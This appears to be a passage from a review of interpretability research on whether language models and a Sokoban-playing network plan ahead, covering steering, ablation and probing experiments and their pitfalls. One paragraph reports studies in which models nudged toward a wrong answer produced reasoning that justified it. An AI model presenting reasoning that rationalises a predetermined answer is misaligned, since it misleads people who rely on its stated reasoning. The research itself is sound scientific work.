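Ordinary grammar offers a simpler test of planning than poetry. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The target is much closer than the rhyme at the end of a line, but this test has the advantage that the sentence contains neither the noun nor anything that sounds like it. The first line of a couplet already contains the sound the model needs.

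They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. A second task involves subtraction, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb should be "is" only if one dog remains. All the models did well on the more common words, "a" and "are". The table shows how the models whose internals they examined did on "an" and "is".

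| Parameters | Correct when "an" is needed | Correct when "is" is needed | Active features for the noun when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely | Few |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance | Many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 8 billion | More often | Always | Many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Always | Many in both cases |

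The small models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### Changing the noun before the article

To find out what the larger models do differently, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, the same kind of tool that Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and activate other features that promote "an".

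The researchers then changed the noun features at "is", before the model had written an article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

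This measurement distinguishes planning the noun in advance from choosing it only after the article. A model could select "an" for an unrelated reason and then choose a profession that begins with a vowel. The finished sentence would be the same, and a probe might still decode "accountant" at "is", because the description suggests it. But changing the noun features would not change the article.

The interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a". The model seems to use "a" by default and to need the noun only when "a" is wrong. So even the 14-billion-parameter model may choose most of its articles without planning.

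The features for "accountant" might promote "an" only because the vector they add to the hidden state happens to resemble the one that the output step uses for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that changing the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much smaller, and boosting the noun features now lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". A direct effect would also satisfy their definition, since a representation of the noun would still cause the article, but the test makes a chance resemblance between vectors an unlikely explanation.

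These experiments measure only the article. To test whether the same features also produce the noun, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Boosting a noun feature can therefore make a model write the noun without preparing an article for it, and that preparation seems to depend on a context that already requires an article.

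The interventions gave similar results for "is 1". Boosting the features for "1" made "is" more likely, and removing them made it less likely. Hanna and Ameisen use this case to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and is just starting that word when it writes "an". They argue that "is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit.

The subtraction task also shows why the timing of the intervention matters. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb to the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the number dropped sharply. After a wrong "is", these models tended to write "1", whatever the correct answer was. So in larger models the verb can determine the number as well as the reverse, and a grammatical sentence is not enough to tell which determined the other.

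### Spanish and Chinese

The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article "el" or "la" has to match the gender of the noun. No model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. Few noun features were active, and those that Hanna and Ameisen found represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. They suggest that Qwen-3's limited ability in Spanish may be the reason.

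Chinese gave better results. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and its noun, like "loaves" in "two loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that break off just before the measure word, then replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten sentences, but they suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to English articles.

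### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also tested for planning with the articles "a" and "an", using the same 23 models as in their rhyme tests. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that call for one noun or the other. They then steered the models from one noun towards the other at a single token near the end of the question, as they had done with rhyme families.

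Steering towards "whale" made the model answer "whale" more often, use "a" more often and use "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. The noun was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested "elephant", steering produced "whale" much less often than a question about whales did. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

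This test doesn't rule out that the model chooses the article first. The steering vector contains everything that differs at that token between the two sets of questions, which may include information about the article. It could promote "a" directly, and the model could then pick a noun to match. Hanna and Ameisen's test is less open to this objection because they selected features that represent the noun.

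Maar and colleagues addressed the problem in a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B, using questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The model had to continue an answer that began "Now there". They steered it from questions whose answer is 3 towards those whose answer is 1. On the keys question, it then wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. But when they gave it the word "is" without steering, it never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the number in some way other than by changing the verb, which suggests that it altered a representation of the answer.

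This control works only because Gemma doesn't adjust the number to fit the verb. It would be much less informative in the largest Qwen-3 models, which often do.

The effect was also rare. On average, steering from 3 to 1 changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. The test seems to have included ten questions of this kind, and if the one about the keys was among them, it alone accounts for 9.3 of the 9.4 percentage points for the verb. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. We would expect this if the model chose the verb without using a representation of the number. Maar and colleagues call their evidence for planning on this task suggestive, and it may come from very few questions.

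### How far ahead do the models plan?

In these tasks, the planned word comes one or two words after the word chosen to fit it. To look for planning over longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

The researchers found that the model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end, features that signal an approaching line ending activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the sound it needs to rhyme. When the researchers boosted these features near the start of the line, the rhyme arrived more than two tokens early. When they suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed correctly before.

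Steering the sound features at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The words before the rhyme also changed, by more than they do when a model samples at random. To see whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them while they kept steering it. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line. They conclude that Qwen-3 represents the rhyme in advance but does little to prepare for it.

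This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that second lines tend to lead to their rhymes in every model they tested, some of which were also Qwen-3 models, but the tests differ. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, and such a strong push towards the rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen's result is therefore good evidence against strong preparation, but weaker evidence against any preparation at all.

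They did find signs of planning over short phrases. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted this feature in an unrelated story, the model wrote "She saw a cat in the night" instead of "She saw a cat and started to follow it". A feature for "dream" similarly led to phrases like "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at best 10% of the steered texts contained the word, prepared for it and remained coherent.

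Hanna and Ameisen also revisited Dong and colleagues' claim that models plan which animal will appear in a story. In Llama-3-8B, their probes predicted the animal from the last token of the prompt with an F1 score (an accuracy measure) of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced that token's hidden states in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually the animal did not change.

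This shows that the models don't rely much on the information at that token, but they could still plan the animal using other parts of the prompt, since later tokens can attend to the opening of the story. The stories also give reason to doubt that the models plan the animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but nothing before the word "fox" points to a fox rather than another small, curious animal.

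### Planning and improvising in code

Computer code might give a model more reason to plan, because a function often has to begin in a way that suits what comes later. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on short Python exercises. They looked for features that meet two criteria while the model is predicting the next token:

- The feature promotes a particular later token, which must rank among the tokens it raises most.
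- Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

They classify a case as improvisation if a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears. They don't classify the case if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be copying it, or if the suppression produces nonsense.

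In one exercise, the model has to write a function that sorts pairs by their second element. In Python, the second element has index 1, so the solution contains `key=lambda x: x[1]`. When the model is about to write the comma before `key`, a feature that promotes "1" is already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, so the "1" never appeared and the function failed its tests. The model's choice to write the comma seems to depend on what it will write afterwards.

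Another example from Nainani and colleagues is less convincing. The task is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, and the model uses the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. They trace its plan for the "2" in (n + 2) back to the word "find" near the start of the prompt. But at that point the model has not yet processed the description of what the function should compute, so its hidden state there can't contain a plan for this formula. The suppression did change the solution, but perhaps only because it made a "2" less likely in general.

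The researchers found planning in 13 of 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved, and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label. The model could also switch between the two within a single exercise, and the researchers found no rule that predicts which it will use.

They also gave the model the line about the carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used with Claude. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma appears to have improvised its line, whereas Claude had represented candidate endings in advance. But this is one poem, and the search could have missed a plan that the sparse autoencoders don't capture. The autoencoders cover only the MLP layers and were trained on the base model, not the instruction-tuned one.

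### Cases on which the definitions disagree

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning and Nainani and colleagues' each include cases that the other leaves out, although the second may seem stricter. The clearest example is "an accountant", which Hanna and Ameisen count as planning because a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an". Nainani and colleagues' second criterion also requires that suppressing the feature change a token between the next one and the target. Here the next token is "an" and the target follows immediately, so there is no such token, and the case can't count as planning however strongly the noun determines the article. This may be an oversight, since they say elsewhere that their criteria work at any distance, including one token.

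Conversely, an example can meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria for planning but not Hanna and Ameisen's. Suppose a feature for "fox" were active before the model wrote "a small, curious fox", and suppressing it made the model write "an old, sleepy cat" instead. This would meet Nainani and colleagues' criteria because the next word, the words after it and the target would all have changed. Hanna and Ameisen would also require "small, curious" to suit a fox better than it suits other animals. If it doesn't, the feature has changed the earlier words without making them a better lead-in to "fox".

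| Case | Hanna and Ameisen | Nainani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of "accountant" causes "an" | Planning | Not planning, read literally |
| Suppressing "fox" changes the whole phrase, but the original words suit any animal | Not planning | Planning |

This difference affects how we should read the 13 exercises, because suppressing a feature can send a program down another path for many reasons, and the criteria don't require the original path to have prepared for the target. The comma before `key` does look like preparation, since the model needs it to add the sorting rule, but the criteria would have accepted the case without this link.

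### Does planning grow with size?

Planning grows with model size within Qwen-3. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters always write "a", mid-sized models succeed when enough features for the noun are active, and the 14-billion-parameter model succeeds most of the time. The same trend appears with Chinese measure words and short phrases. Pre-caching, measured by the myopia gap, also grew with size in Pythia.

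This is compatible with Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal. They show that a strong intervention can change which articles a small model writes, while Hanna and Ameisen measure whether a model chooses the right article without intervention. A small model may have a link from noun to article that is usually too weak to overcome its tendency to write "a".

Larger models are also better at the tasks themselves, which can look like more planning. When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at the last word of the first line, the share of Qwen3 completions that took the new rhyme rose from 1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 76% at 32 billion. Much of this rise may only mean that the smallest models can't rhyme. In Llama-3 the share was 87% at 3 billion parameters and 75% at 70 billion. The subtraction task avoids this problem, because even the small models can work out the number.

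The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B at the line break suggests that a larger model does not always plan more than a smaller one from another family. With so few families, the effect of size is hard to separate from differences in architecture and training data.

Instruction tuning has mixed effects. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in tuned models, both in rhymes and in answers to neutral questions. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". In Nainani and colleagues' exercises, the base version of Gemma solved all 11 that the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had planned. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, all six would have been in the planned group about 1.3% of the time. However, the planned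 exercises may simply be harder.

The base model's mistakes suggest it was also planning, but not always for the right token. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan.

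This evidence does not show what frontier models do. Causal tests have covered open models of up to 70 billion parameters for rhyme, 32 billion for articles in answers and 2 billion for code. Hanna and Ameisen could not study more complex planning because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters perform poorly on the tasks, and few larger open models have the transcoders that their method needs. A larger model might plan over whole paragraphs, or it might solve the same tasks with less planning.

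Models trained to reason at length could differ too. In ordinary training, the text supplies the correct article even when the model has predicted the wrong one, so failing to plan does little harm. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its mistakes. Their experiments don't test this. Qwen-3 models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers turned this off for the subtraction and couplet tasks.

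Some behavioural evidence comes from models that do write out their reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite studies in which a prompt nudged models, including newer reasoning models, towards a wrong answer, and the models often produced reasoning that justified it. The answer must then have influenced the steps that supposedly led to it. But because the prompt suggested that answer, these studies do not show that a model would choose its own answer before reasoning towards it.

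## Which tests can tell a plan from a by-product?

Causal tests of planning have gone furthest in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network learned from rewards for solving levels, with no built-in search procedure or model of how moves change the board.

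The network, a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is easier to test than a language model. It has a hidden state for every square in each of its three layers, so researchers can edit what it holds about a single square. It also runs all three layers three times before each move, which lets researchers follow how the hidden states change between runs. Unlike Leela, it carries its hidden states over to later moves, so it could store a future push without that push affecting the present move, much as a language model could pre-cache a word.

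### Routes in the hidden states

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Other probes predicted the direction of the agent's own next step onto the square. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the same square of the raw board, but that baseline is weak because one square shows whether there is a wall or a box, not whether a route should pass through it. Adding the eight surrounding squares improved the baseline considerably, but a route can depend on much more of the board.

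When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on their own DRC, and the probes could predict at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. These networks clearly encode future pushes. But a level may have only a few sensible solutions, and a network could work out a route but choose its moves by some other rule.

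### What each test can establish

Four kinds of test go beyond decoding.

| Test | What a positive result supports | What would count against planning |
|---|---|---|
| Change an encoded later move and see what the agent does when it gets there | The encoding helps bring the move about | The agent makes the original move anyway |
| Change an encoded later move and examine the choices before it | The later move shapes earlier choices | Only the later move changes, and nothing before it prepares for the new one |
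| Look for rival futures and strengthen or weaken one of them | The network represents alternatives and selects between them | The choice stays the same however strong the rival becomes |
| Change the circumstances midway | The network revises its plan | The encoded route still runs through a new wall, or changes only after the agent has changed course |

The most direct test of planning is to edit a future push that the network represents and check whether its earlier moves change, because they would stay the same if the network were merely storing the push for later. Planning doesn't require the network to consider rival routes, since it can plan by working out just one. If researchers find no rivals, that is evidence against search but not against planning.

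A change in the hidden state is weak evidence of planning unless it happens at the right time, because a state that only reflected what the agent was about to do would also change when a new wall changed the agent's behaviour.

### Changing the route

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it can push a box to its target by a short or a long route. It normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

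In the three layers, edits meant to change the agent's path succeeded in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of levels, and edits meant to change the box's route succeeded in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6%. Random vectors of similar length also sent the agent along the long path in about 30% of levels. The random vectors' success varied so much that at least one of the five in the third layer must have worked in more than 60% of levels. If a level offers only two paths, almost any disturbance of the short one may leave the agent with the long one. The box result in the third layer is more convincing, because random vectors succeeded in that test only 4.1% of the time.

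Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels that the agent can't solve greedily. Their edits changed the direction of a box as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They used this looser measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. However, three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success 87% of the time, so the higher figure may reflect only the extra attempts. They also edited only the square where the box or agent currently stood. This shows that the encoded direction affects the push made from that square, but not that the encoding of a later push affects the current one.

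Another experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to showing that. In each of 200 further levels, one box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the near box onto the near target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish the level. The agent makes this mistake in every level unless it has extra time before its first move.

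In one version of the experiment, Bush and colleagues edited only the hidden state at the corridor entrance, adding the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor. In many levels, the agent then pushed the near box out of the way and solved the level. The edit concerned a later step, and the agent changed an earlier push to make that step possible. The push depends on the later step as "an" depends on "accountant", but the push also determines whether the agent can solve the level at all.

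A simpler possible explanation is that the vector discourages pushing the near box onto the edited square, without representing the walk down the corridor. Editing a square deeper inside the corridor would be a better test. The results by layer do suggest that information about the agent's path is distinct from information about the box's route. In the second layer, edits to the agent's path worked very well, while edits to the box's route did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, edits to the box's route worked much better than edits to the agent's path.

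### Two routes at once

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by comparing several plans. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the amount of extra time that helped on a level did not match how much work a standard search algorithm needed.

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found rival routes by examining the network's individual channels. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer holds for every square. Many channels each stand for one direction, so a high value at a square means, for example, that a box there will move right. The network's weights extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

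In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the inhibitory connections between channels for different directions, both routes stayed active. This is better evidence of competition than the Leela experiment with two lines of play, because the researchers observed the competing routes inside the network, before it computed move probabilities.

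They also tested how the network chooses between routes. They started it with two unfinished routes already in its hidden states, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter route when the longer one was three squares short and the shorter one two. It seems to favour whichever route connects to the target first, and it usually takes short routes because they take less time to build. It therefore selects between alternatives without calculating how many steps each would take.

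The researchers found similar channels and route-building weights in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting points. Most of these networks also showed competition between directions.

### New walls and extra time

Partway through some games, Bush and colleagues added a wall to block the route their probe had decoded. In all five examples they show, the decoded route changed to go around the wall. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in three of five examples. These examples are illustrations and don't establish success rates. Still, we wouldn't expect the old route to persist in the other two if the network worked out its route afresh from each board. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

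Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a route can disappear. When a growing route runs into a wall, the channel takes a negative value there. The weights that extend a route then spread the negative value back along it, weakening it and allowing another to form. They tested this on 512 levels by making the negative values positive. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. In one large level, the encoded route then went straight through the wall.

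Giving the agent extra time before it acts is a cleaner test of timing. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, and its network ran 15 times during those steps in each game. With each run, the decoded routes tended to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. Since the agent hadn't moved, the routes can't have changed in response to its actions.

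The agent also needed more time when it had to look further ahead. In another set of levels, it solved at least half of those with a two-square corridor without any extra steps, but needed three extra steps to do the same with a 14-square corridor. We would expect this if the network extends a route backwards from the far end and avoids blocking the entrance only once the route reaches it.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. When the agent failed a level that it could solve with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. Six extra steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the agent had been circling to gain time.

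The decoded plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles and by 0.60 during other steps at the same stage of the game. But its F1 score was lower when a circle began, 51% compared with 68%, so it had more room to improve. The more convincing evidence is that when the researchers made the agent wait instead of walking in a circle, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels.

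Bush and colleagues also saved copies of the network during training. The better their probes could read routes in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given extra time. This could happen because many abilities improve together during training. The edits at the corridor entrance are stronger evidence of a link, since they let the agent solve levels that it otherwise solves only with extra time.

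### A stored path that matters only at a distance

Even when a network plans, some of its information about the future may be a by-product. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees, in which nodes branch out from a root. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order and specifies the goal node. The model outputted the correct path from the root to the goal for 99.7% of new trees.

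To choose the next node, the model starts at the goal and moves one node up the tree in each layer after the first. It can therefore work back through five connections before it writes anything. The later nodes determine which node it chooses next because it reaches that node by working back through them.

At the same time, the model traces other pieces of path and stores them at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. A linear probe read these pieces with an F1 score of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the hidden states at these positions with those from another tree. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, hardly any at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

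The stored pieces are decodable on short paths but don't affect the model's choice there. The model uses them only on long paths, where it combines them with the path it has traced from the goal. A researcher who tested only short paths would have found the encoding and concluded that the model doesn't use it, which is true only for short paths.

### How interventions can mislead

An edit can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. In Bush and colleagues' experiments, stronger edits worked better up to a point and then worse. Editing more squares helped weak edits but made strong ones work less well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that very strong edits could make the agent move at random. When an edit pushes the network into such a state, a failure is poor evidence against planning, and a change in behaviour may only be a sign of damage.

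Ablation can have the same problem. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the DRC's hidden states with their average values at the start of every step, the agent solved no levels. This shows only that the network needs its hidden states. They therefore tried erasing only what a channel had carried over from earlier steps, letting the network recompute the channel from what it had just observed. Ablating the 59 channels that represent routes in this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Ablating a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

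An intervention can also change more than its target. The 2024 probe for the agent's own moves had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it produced the intended move only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% if any of three alternative moves counted. Directly editing the channels for the agent's moves succeeded 53.2% of the time by the looser measure. According to the 2025 paper, the earlier probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. A test that relied on the probe would have greatly underestimated how much the network uses this information.

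A steering test can also give a false success when the edited components carry extra information. In the 2025 paper, the most effective edits, which succeeded 99.7% of the time, were to channels that hold only the agent's next move. If an edit meant to change a distant push also altered these channels, it would change the agent's next move even if the plan had no effect. A high success rate in steering is therefore weak evidence of planning unless researchers know what the edited components represent.

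Brinkmann and colleagues used a method called causal scrubbing to deal with this. Suppose a researcher believes that one attention head carries only the node three steps above the goal. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on a different tree that has the same node in that place. If the belief is right, the model should perform as well as before, even though everything else about the tree has changed. They measured this as

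share of performance recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacement, L_model is the normal loss and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly. For paths of up to five steps, the share was close to 100%. On longer paths, the same replacements in the last two layers made the model confidently wrong, so those heads must also do something else.

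Ablating one component can have no visible effect if the network has redundant copies of it. The rhyme-copying heads in Gemma-3-27B, for example, mattered only as a group. The DRC has three to six channels for each direction in which it can push a box, so ablating one channel might have little effect even if the network depends on the group.

A network can also repair its plan after an edit. After Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the DRC towards a poor route, it usually found a better one and followed it. A test that made one edit and measured only the game's outcome could have missed the edit's effect. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits to the short route at every step, which prevents this kind of recovery but makes it harder to tell how much of the new behaviour would have lasted without the repetition.

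Finally, the choice of inputs can favour one explanation. Jenner and colleagues altered their chess boards in ways that misled Leela but hardly affected a much weaker network. Suppose simple patterns add 3 to a move's score, look-ahead adds 2, and the altered board removes only look-ahead's contribution. Patching between the two boards will attribute the whole difference of 2 to look-ahead and nothing to the patterns, although the patterns contribute more to the score. Patching can locate look-ahead here, but it can't show how much the choice of move depends on it.

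Bush and colleagues designed Sokoban levels with one short path and one long one, and edits to the agent's path succeeded in at least 90% of them. Comparable edits in the 2024 study had an average effect of 7.1% on standard difficult levels. The two groups also used different networks and edited different numbers of squares, so the choice of levels may explain only part of this gap.
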